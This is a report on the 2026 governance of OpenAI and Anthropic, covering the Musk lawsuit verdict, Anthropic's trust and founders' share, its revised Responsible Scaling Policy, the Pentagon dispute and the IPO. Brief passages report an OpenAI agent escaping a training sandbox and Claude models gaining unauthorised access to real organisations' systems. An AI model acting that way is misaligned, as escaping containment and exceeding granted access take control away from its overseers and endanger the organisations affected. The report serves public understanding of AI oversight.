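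The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May 2026 and had a unanimous verdict by 10:23, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). They decided only that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion, but she accepted its finding and dismissed the claims the same day, including the one against Microsoft.

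Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so he needed a breach that had happened, or that he had discovered, after August 2021. He pointed to Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said had removed the caps on profit. OpenAI pointed to 2017, when his direct donations stopped, and to 2019, when it set up the for-profit company. Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to decide this dispute before trial because it depended on facts, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports.

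The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Musk's donations had created a trust. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" because, he said, it showed that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. That goes further than the jury did, since it answered a question about timing and was not asked about Musk's motives.

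Musk said on 19 May that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and dismissed the verdict as a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder, 2026). It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. It would be difficult to win, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one. For now, the two attorneys general remain the main outsiders who can hold OpenAI to its mission.

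### Limits that every company would have to accept

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for training and testing. OpenAI says it then paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports, had resigned and called its culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. The September pause partly supports this reply, though OpenAI acted after the agent had escaped. Robinson's criticism carries weight because outsiders learn about the risks of OpenAI's models largely from the kind of report he oversaw.

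On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people superintelligence may become (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that caused humanity to lose control of its future.

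They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its advantage is that it is a single number companies can calculate before they turn a model into a product. But scores are comparable only if companies test their models on the same text, and a good score does not show what a model will do with its abilities. Altman and Brockman partly allowed for this by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do.

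Their proposal would not be binding as written, because it does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind. Its own Charter goes further, because its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival doesn't depend on anyone else's agreement. The attorneys general made the new company adopt the Charter as its guiding principles. But Not For Private Gain pointed out that the promise to stop competing would bind the company legally only if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, which it had not done.

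OpenAI hopes to list its shares, which would test these arrangements. Goldman (2026) wrote in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the verdict could clear the way for a widely anticipated public offering, since Musk had wanted to break up the company. A listing would not by itself end the foundation's right to appoint directors. But new stock would dilute its 26% stake, making it easier for other shareholders to remove a director it supported. If its stake fell to 15%, they would need 78% of the votes it didn't hold, compared with 90% at the closing. A listing would also lower the threshold for shareholders to sue over the balance between mission and profit.

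## Anthropic: leaving OpenAI and dividing control between a trust and the founders

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, ahead of OpenAI. Two groups now share control of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect four of the seven directors. The seven founders, former colleagues at OpenAI, fill the other three seats through a single special share, which also decides most other shareholder votes. Investors can't outvote the founders unless the founders disagree among themselves.

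### Why the founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei ran research at OpenAI until he resigned in December 2020. He started Anthropic in early 2021 with his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

Accounts of their reasons for leaving differ mainly over Microsoft. According to Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, members of Amodei's team thought Microsoft had received more access to the technology than Altman had described. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he had not left because of the Microsoft deal or because he objected to selling AI. He had helped build and sell GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. He said he wanted to develop powerful AI more cautiously and honestly, and found it unproductive to keep arguing against someone else's vision.

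The two accounts are more similar than they seem. The complaint in Hao's book was about what Altman had told his staff, and people who think their boss has misled them may well see the problem as trust rather than Microsoft. But by 2024 Anthropic had taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, so Amodei had a reason to play down any objection to relying on a technology giant.

According to Morley and colleagues, who designed the trust, the founders believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. They therefore set up a public benefit corporation, which could sell shares from the start, rather than a charity. Its purpose in the 2021 charter, quoted by Willison (2026), was to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Anthropic later changed the aim to humanity's long-term benefit but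 kept the word "responsibly".

### A shareholder with nothing to gain

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company created the trust. A public benefit corporation's directors may weigh the interests of people other than shareholders, but they have little incentive to, because shareholders elect them, can sue them and often pay them in stock. This matters most when a product can harm people who never dealt with the company. Customers can demand a lower price or a safer product, but a member of the public who might be hurt in an AI-assisted attack has no bargaining power. Anthropic therefore created a shareholder that can vote but has no financial stake in the company's profits.

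Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid work whose burden would clearly far outweigh its benefit.

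Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trustees also have no veto over major transactions. The charter that Fried and Reiter examined in their paper on the Ben & Jerry's case entitled the trust only to five days' notice of some of them. Events requiring notice include the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

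If Anthropic's trustees believed that Amodei was about to release a dangerous model, they could not order him to stop, but they could urge the directors they had elected to intervene, and replace any who refused. The charter apparently lets the trust remove its directors at any time without giving a reason. Four directors who agreed with the trustees could then outvote the other three and overrule or dismiss Amodei. OpenAI's board used the same power against Altman in 2023, but Anthropic's trustees would have to act through the directors, and they would first have to learn of the danger.

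No published rule reserves Anthropic's release decisions for its board. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said he had not seen "any explicit mandate" that managers must defer to the directors on such questions. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quoted him on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, has a committee with a written power to halt a release.

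Anthropic's trustees also have weaker safety duties than OpenAI's directors, who may consider only the mission when they decide a safety question. The trustees must balance the same interests as the company, including shareholders' returns. Fried and Reiter pointed out that the trustees and the directors they elect never have to ignore profit and could always put it first. Anthropic would reply that the flexibility is deliberate. It wrote in 2023 that it had designed the trust for extreme events and didn't expect it to intervene in ordinary business.

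### Slow appointments and secret terms

Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a forerunner of the trust, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would start electing directors in 2023. The final version gave the trust one seat on a board of five. It would get a second seat in May 2026 or once Anthropic had raised $5 billion, whichever came first, and a third in May 2027 or at $6 billion. Anthropic said that young companies work best with simple governance, and that a gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an untested design.

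The company raised money so fast, including $30 billion in February 2026 alone, that the dates became irrelevant. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven and gave the trust four seats, but the trust was slow to use its rights. Its fourth director, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, joined in April 2026. Another of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May after two years on the board, so the trust had a full set of directors for only a few weeks.

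By 7 October, the trust had still not filled Kreps's seat, according to loops. The trust had elected three of the remaining six directors and shareholders the other three, and Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break a tie. The vacancy therefore disabled Anthropic's best-known safeguard for more than four months, because the trust's directors could not win a vote against Amodei unless another director joined them.

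Outsiders disagree about which directors the trust elected. In April 2026, Fried and Reiter listed Daniela Amodei among the trust's four and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, among the shareholders' directors. The October list by loops put Liddell among the trust's directors and Amodei among the shareholders', though loops placed Liddell by elimination. A seat may have changed hands between the two lists. If Fried and Reiter were right, Amodei, who is a founder, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, was one of the directors meant to provide independent oversight.

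The trustees' own seats have also stood empty at times. In January 2026 the trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, as Anthropic (2026) announced, and even then it had only three of its five members. He was no longer a trustee in October, when Lichtenberg listed four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. He is the only one left of the first five trustees.
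- Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security, and who joined in October.

For years the public knew the trust mostly from Anthropic's own summaries. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In June 2024 the site got Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware. The charter showed what votes were needed to change the trust's powers, but AI Lab Watch concluded in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that its concerns all still stood in some form.

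Three other documents were still private in October 2026, when loops urged Anthropic to publish two of them: the trust agreement and a voting agreement that may restrict whom the trust can appoint. The third is a contract on investors' rights. Under the charter in force that spring, some matters listed in the contract could require the consent of either the investors' director or 61% of the board. The trust's majority of four directors out of seven was only 57%, so it might not have been able to decide those matters alone. Anthropic had dropped this rule from its charter by October, though loops thought the contract probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

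### Five classes of share

The prospectus of October 2026 divides Anthropic's stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote a share on general matters | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
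| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the directors the trust doesn't elect | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |

Class N stock keeps Anthropic's strategic investors from voting for directors. Amazon and Google can sell their Class N shares, which then generally convert to voting Class A stock. They still have influence as suppliers, much as Microsoft did at OpenAI. Anthropic also put Class N shares worth about 5% of the company into a fund for public benefit, so those shares carry no votes either.

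The founders' share of control was a late addition. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and that these were meant to insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic needed existing shareholders' approval for the plan and asked for it in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

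Those shareholders gave up the right to fill a board seat of their own. Anthropic had created the seat in 2023 for its later investors, so that the board would directly represent their views "into the future". Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist at Spark Capital, held it. Under the new structure, the founders' share decides the election of every director whom the trust doesn't choose.

### What the founders' share does in a vote

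The founders' share always has however many votes are needed to make up 50.1% of the total. If the Class A shares have a total of *A* votes, the founders' share has (0.501 / 0.499) × *A*, or about 1.004 × *A*.

Suppose there are 1,000 Class A votes and all of them go against the founders. The founders' share then has 1,004 votes, so they still win. If Anthropic doubles the Class A votes to 2,000 by selling new stock, the founders' share grows to 2,008 votes. Selling new stock therefore never ends the founders' majority, as it could if they held ten-vote shares. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote", as Lichtenberg reported.

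The founders would need other shareholders' support only if a decision required more than a simple majority. To reach two-thirds of all votes, for example, they would also need about a third of the Class A votes. They could block any such proposal on their own.

The seven founders vote their share together, and a majority of them decides how. If no majority agrees, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the Class A holders split 60% to 40% in favour of a proposal, the founders' 50.1% would divide into about 30.1% for and 20% against. The final result would still be 60% to 40%, so the ordinary shareholders would decide. A minority of founders therefore can't take control during a disagreement, but it might stop the others from forming a majority and so leave the decision to the ordinary shareholders, which would give investors a strong interest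 in any dispute among the founders.

Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The public benefit fund's 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, so there are roughly 17 billion shares in total. The table shows what the founders would own after various gifts, leaving aside any new stock.

| Portion given away | Shares left per founder | All seven founders' ownership | Votes of the founders' share |
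|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 million | About 10% | 50.1% |
| 80% | 48 million | About 2% | 50.1% |
| 98% | 4.8 million | About 0.2% | 50.1% |

According to Lichtenberg, a founder can give away as much as 98% and still have a say over the special share. The gifts would give the founders less reason to put profit ahead of safety, but would also leave other people to bear almost all the consequences of any mistake the founders made.

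The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders can direct it. If only three were left, two of them could control 50.1% of the votes in Anthropic.

Once the share is gone, Class A holders would elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, but they might have to wait to replace those directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explained that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with only one group up for election each year. American companies once used such boards to resist hostile takeovers. The trust would keep its majority because its share has no expiry date, so a buyer who acquired every Class A share would still control only a minority of the board.

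### Who can overrule the trust

From the start, Anthropic allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch", and Anthropic calls it a "failsafe". The company reasoned that nobody designs such a structure correctly at the first attempt. The required majority was to grow as the trust gained power, because by then Anthropic would have learned more and the stakes would be higher. The trustees could also agree on changes with the shareholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors.

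The exact numbers were not public until AI Lab Watch obtained the charter. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, from November 2024 onwards shareholders could change the trust with 85% of the votes, or by another route that required, among other things, the approval of the holders of 75% of the founders' voting stock. Neither rule made it easy for outside investors to remove the trustees.

Anthropic then rewrote its charter in September 2026, and loops expected another amendment just before the listing. According to loops, the September version had no provision for shareholders to override the trust, so any remaining override had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholder.

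Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The cover page supports part of this reading. Anthropic states there that the trust elects and removes its own directors, so the founders can't dismiss them with 50.1% of the general vote. Overruling the trust must therefore require some further consent. The employees' Class E shares could supply it, since they vote only on a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

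But the cover page doesn't list what employees vote on or state what majority could change the trust. Stokel-Walker described changes to the structure as very difficult and as needing substantial agreement from several parties, which could include more than founders and employees. Mowshowitz's reading is plausible, but the summary of share classes doesn't prove it.

If he is right, the switch that protected investors from overreaching trustees in 2023 would now protect the founders because of their share. Outside shareholders can no longer form a majority of the general vote without the founders, who would need to persuade only their own staff, whose wealth depends heavily on the company's stock. At OpenAI in 2023, employees had no formal vote on the board's decision but reversed it by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could have a legal means of reversing such a decision.

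### The case for keeping investors out

If Anthropic delayed its best model for six months because tests suggested the model was dangerous, and its share price halved, a hedge fund could not win a board seat, because the trust and the founders fill all seven. At an ordinary listed company, the fund could buy stock, propose its own directors and campaign to replace the chief executive. Anthropic's directors could wait until they were satisfied with the model, and investors who disagreed could only sell their shares.

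Anthropic argues in the prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have a better claim to that role than most founders because they understand the technology, gave up senior jobs at OpenAI, and proposed a check on their own power in their first investment documents, when they could have raised money without one.

Fried and Reiter defended the trust as it stood before the listing, on different grounds. They feared that trustees completely protected from removal might do too much as well as too little, and might wreck a company without making anyone safer, as they thought OpenAI's board had nearly done. They argued that the possibility of removal should discourage trustees from acting unreasonably. They also doubted that shareholders would remove trustees when humanity was really in danger, partly because of the public criticism that would follow.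 But that restraint depends on the shareholders recognising the danger. If the trustees and the investors disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, which is the most likely kind of dispute, each side would think the other was being unreasonable.

### Who restrains the founders

The founders' share would also protect a decision to drop a safety promise. Anthropic had already relaxed part of its safety policy in February 2026, before the share existed, so pressure from voting shareholders is not the only threat to its commitments. The company also still needs money. Shareholders can refuse to buy more stock, and a low share price would make it harder to pay staff and buy computing power.

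Critics object that the seven founders now answer to nobody. This is true of them as shareholders, since no vote can take away their share while enough of them stay together. They are more accountable as managers, because the directors elected by the trust can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive and the founders' 50.1% can't prevent this. The trust is therefore the main check on the founders, and its independence matters more now than when investors had their own board seat.

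The founders have several ways to influence the trust. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before they choose a new trustee. Frazier thought the company's part in selecting the first trustees could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on their independence, and he called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally requires an independent committee to nominate directors, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder. The trust's power to elect most of the board was meant to restrain Anthropic's managers, but it also qualifies the company for this exemption, which Anthropic used to put Daniela Amodei, a founder and manager, on its nominating committee.

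Nobody outside the company supervises the trustees closely either. Fried and Reiter described people in this position as "agents without principals", because they serve humanity in general and humanity can't dismiss them. OpenAI's foundation at least answers to two attorneys general. An Anthropic trustee who did nothing for years would mainly risk the other trustees not renewing his or her term.

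### Whether the trustees can judge the risk

Mowshowitz thought the trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The four trustees as of October 2026 have run large organisations, including a central bank, and two know a good deal about national security. None has made a career in AI safety research. Stubbs, the only working scientist, is best known for his work on the expansion of the universe.

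Technical expertise matters less if the trustees only have to pick good directors. Bernanke doesn't need to know how to test a language model to recognise an executive who avoids difficult questions. The trustees can also ask Anthropic for information and resources, which might let them pay for expert advice. A trust full of AI researchers would have had conflicts of interest, since many of the people with the right knowledge work for Anthropic or its competitors, own stock in them, or hope to be hired by them.

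The directors also have much the same gap. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan runs a drug company, so he has had to judge whether the evidence for a product is strong enough to justify selling it. But neither man is an AI specialist, and they depend on Anthropic's managers to tell them what its models can do and how the tests went. OpenAI's directors depended on Altman in the same way before they dismissed him.

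The trustees' right to information could help with this, if they know what to ask for. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was the only prominent alignment researcher among the first five trustees. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

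## Anthropic: what happened to its commitments under pressure

Christiano also helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it adopted in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. In February 2026 it made that promise depend largely on its competitors. The same week, it refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, and the US government moved to cut off its business. In April it withheld a new model from the general public for about two months, and in September Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

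### The promise to pause

Anthropic based the policy loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set stricter laboratory rules for more dangerous germs, and created AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that did the same for AI models. It placed its 2023 models at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

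The company would look for these abilities as follows:

1. Staff would test a model every time its effective compute (the computing power behind it, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months.
2. They would set the tests to trigger early, leaving room for roughly a sixfold increase before the model became dangerous.
3. If a test triggered and the next level's security was not ready, they would pause training.
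4. They could resume once the security was in place, or if closer study showed that the test had been too cautious.

In the worst case, a model would pass the trigger point just after one test. Staff would catch it at the next test, after at most a fourfold increase, which was still within the sixfold margin.

Anthropic (2023) stated its central promise in bold type: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety rules. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and not to use the equal danger of other companies' models as an excuse. The only exception it described was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and even then it would consult governments first. The board could change any of this after consulting the trust,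 so the promise was never binding.

Anthropic still advertised its pause commitment. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to a British government initiative, called the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was adopting "unilaterally".

The policy did change what the company built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. But it also loosened the rules. In October 2024 it admitted some small lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late, and then extended the interval between tests to six months. It dropped the fixed sixfold margin because its staff couldn't measure it reliably. In the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to stop. It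 argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk. Anthropic (2026) lists these changes publicly, with its reasons. None is outrageous by itself, but most left its managers more discretion.

### What the 2026 version changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, called it the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separated what Anthropic would do itself from the measures it thought the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

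| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Must delay in only two situations, both defined by competitors' progress |
| If competitors' models are as dangerous | No excuse | Can help justify going ahead, if the board and the trust approve |
| Future safeguards | Required before training or release | Mostly public goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
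| Reports on risk | Test results, where possible | A full report every three to six months |

The two situations appear in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model it has built or is about to build. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Neither applies if Anthropic is closely matched with even one careless competitor, which is the kind of race it said it was preparing for.

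Anthropic has also kept adjusting what "highly capable" means. In February it meant, in practice, a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. In July Anthropic specified that a model would not qualify if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic wanted to detect a runaway acceleration, but the change narrows the conditions under which it must delay. The company had clarified in April that it might pause in other cases too. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it "would strongly consider pausing" in those cases, which it had always been free to do.

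Under the new rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the risks are acceptable and inform the board and the trust afterwards. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger from other companies' models, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. In April Anthropic also gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. The trust has no other powers over safety decisions, and the board only has to consult the trustees before removing these.

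### A race that was already under way

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials finished there were more powerful models to assess. The second was that the federal government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. The third was that one company alone might be unable to meet the highest safety levels. Anthropic (2026) cited a report from the research organisation RAND that called the strongest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible".

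Anthropic justified the rewrite with the familiar argument that if one company stops, the least careful ones set the pace. It added that the company that stopped would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, took significant responsibility for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for this. A critic replied in the comments that the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy was "of course massive", and that Anthropic could have written the condition down from the start. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy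 v3*, many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth much.

The 2023 text mostly supports the critics, because in it Anthropic refused to treat competitors' behaviour as an excuse. Its argument about careless rivals is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it was already racing OpenAI and Google. Both companies adopted similar frameworks within months, so the industry responded better than it might have. The change by 2026 was that the next safety levels were getting close and looked very expensive.

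The board had the authority to make the decision but had to consult the trust first. The trustees' advice is not public. At the time, the trust had not yet appointed its fourth director and probably still had unfilled trustee seats. The rewrite hurt Anthropic's credibility somewhat but did not reduce its revenue, and it removed a potentially enormous future expense.

### Two limits on military use

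Anthropic's talks with the US Defense Department broke down that same week. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026), the company insisted that nobody use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. President Trump told government agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger national security.

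The Pentagon had acted under two laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts. Tannenbaum's *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues* reports that a federal court blocked one designation while the broader one remained in force. Judge Rita Lin issued the order blocking the first designation in California on 26 March. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused for now to suspend the broader one, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case continued (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)).

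On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful. In her 59-page decision, quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But Whitford (2026) warned in *US judge’s forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation not courts' final word* that related litigation was pending and appeals were possible. In September Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was probably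 relying on the designation that the Washington court had left in place.

The most obvious cost was a $200 million government deal, which SupplyChainBrain reported collapsed when the department demanded unrestricted access. The deal was worth little more than 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which Mowshowitz put at $16.8 billion. The designation could cost far more, because it also discourages military contractors from using Claude. Anthropic's managers appear to have made the decision, and the trust played no visible part.

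This refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss to keep a commitment. It is also in tension with the reasoning behind the February rewrite. Other AI companies signed deals with the Pentagon, so Anthropic refused even though this did not keep AI out of the uses it objected to. A pause by Anthropic alone would similarly not stop other companies from building dangerous models. One difference is that a company can decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong even if its refusal changes nothing, whereas Anthropic justifies a pause by its effect on total risk. Another is that Anthropic could lose the Pentagon's business and stay at the frontier, but it might lose its place there during a long pause.

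### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack computers. The organisations used it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. It was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding them. So Anthropic had a real reason for caution, but that reason would weaken as other companies caught up.

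On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without similar safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Fable's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

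The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't seem to have required any of this. Version 3.0 had four thresholds for dangerous abilities, covering biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic's managers therefore held the model back by choice and could have released it at any time. The trust again played no visible part in the decision.

Anthropic delayed some revenue, but nobody outside the company can say how much. Mowshowitz's figures imply second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. At that rate, a two-month delay cost about $77 million for every 1% that a general release would have added to sales. Some Glasswing organisations may have become paying customers sooner than they otherwise would have, which would offset part of the loss.

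By September Anthropic was stressing how rarely its safeguards inconvenienced users. It said its newest models would interrupt 85% fewer medical and biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted this commercially friendly tone with OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might block legitimate work. Anthropic may simply have made its filters more accurate, but confirming that would also require knowing what share of dangerous requests they still catch.

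### A call to slow down together

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first and largest stage of training AI models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had joined earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. According to The State of AI, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. He publicly accused the AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on testing whether its alignment methods hold up, stayed, but he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

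Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and other well-informed people would give much lower or higher ones. Coxon's complaint is easier to check, and it closely matches what Anthropic had written in February about pressure from competitors.

Days later, Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its most powerful models more slowly. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal and the replies. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis agreed with the direction but thought the details still needed work.

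Anthropic would not slow down alone. Amodei thought that democracies could slow down only so far without losing their lead over China, and that an ambitious global agreement was unlikely. His views implied that the conditions for a long slowdown might never arise.

The promise of access could still be valuable. After OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Evaluators inside the company might notice such incidents sooner, and would be freer than employees to report them. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outsiders at most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Amodei's promise of access did not include a veto.

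Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest smaller steps that a company could take by itself, such as naming the person who can stop a release or publishing how long it spends building a system and how long checking it. Neither would require Anthropic to slow down or reveal how its models work.

Amodei apparently made the decision to announce the proposal, and neither the board nor the trust visibly took part. The proposal has required little of Anthropic so far. Admitting evaluators means sharing some secrets, but Anthropic would not have to slow down until everyone else agreed to do the same.

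### What investors were told

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would describe the danger of human extinction to people buying its shares. The State of AI argued that talking about extinction had until then had few downsides for Anthropic and had even helped its brand. A prospectus is different because investors can sue over misleading statements in it.

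*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also listed its dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business. Mowshowitz found the treatment of extinction brief, and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

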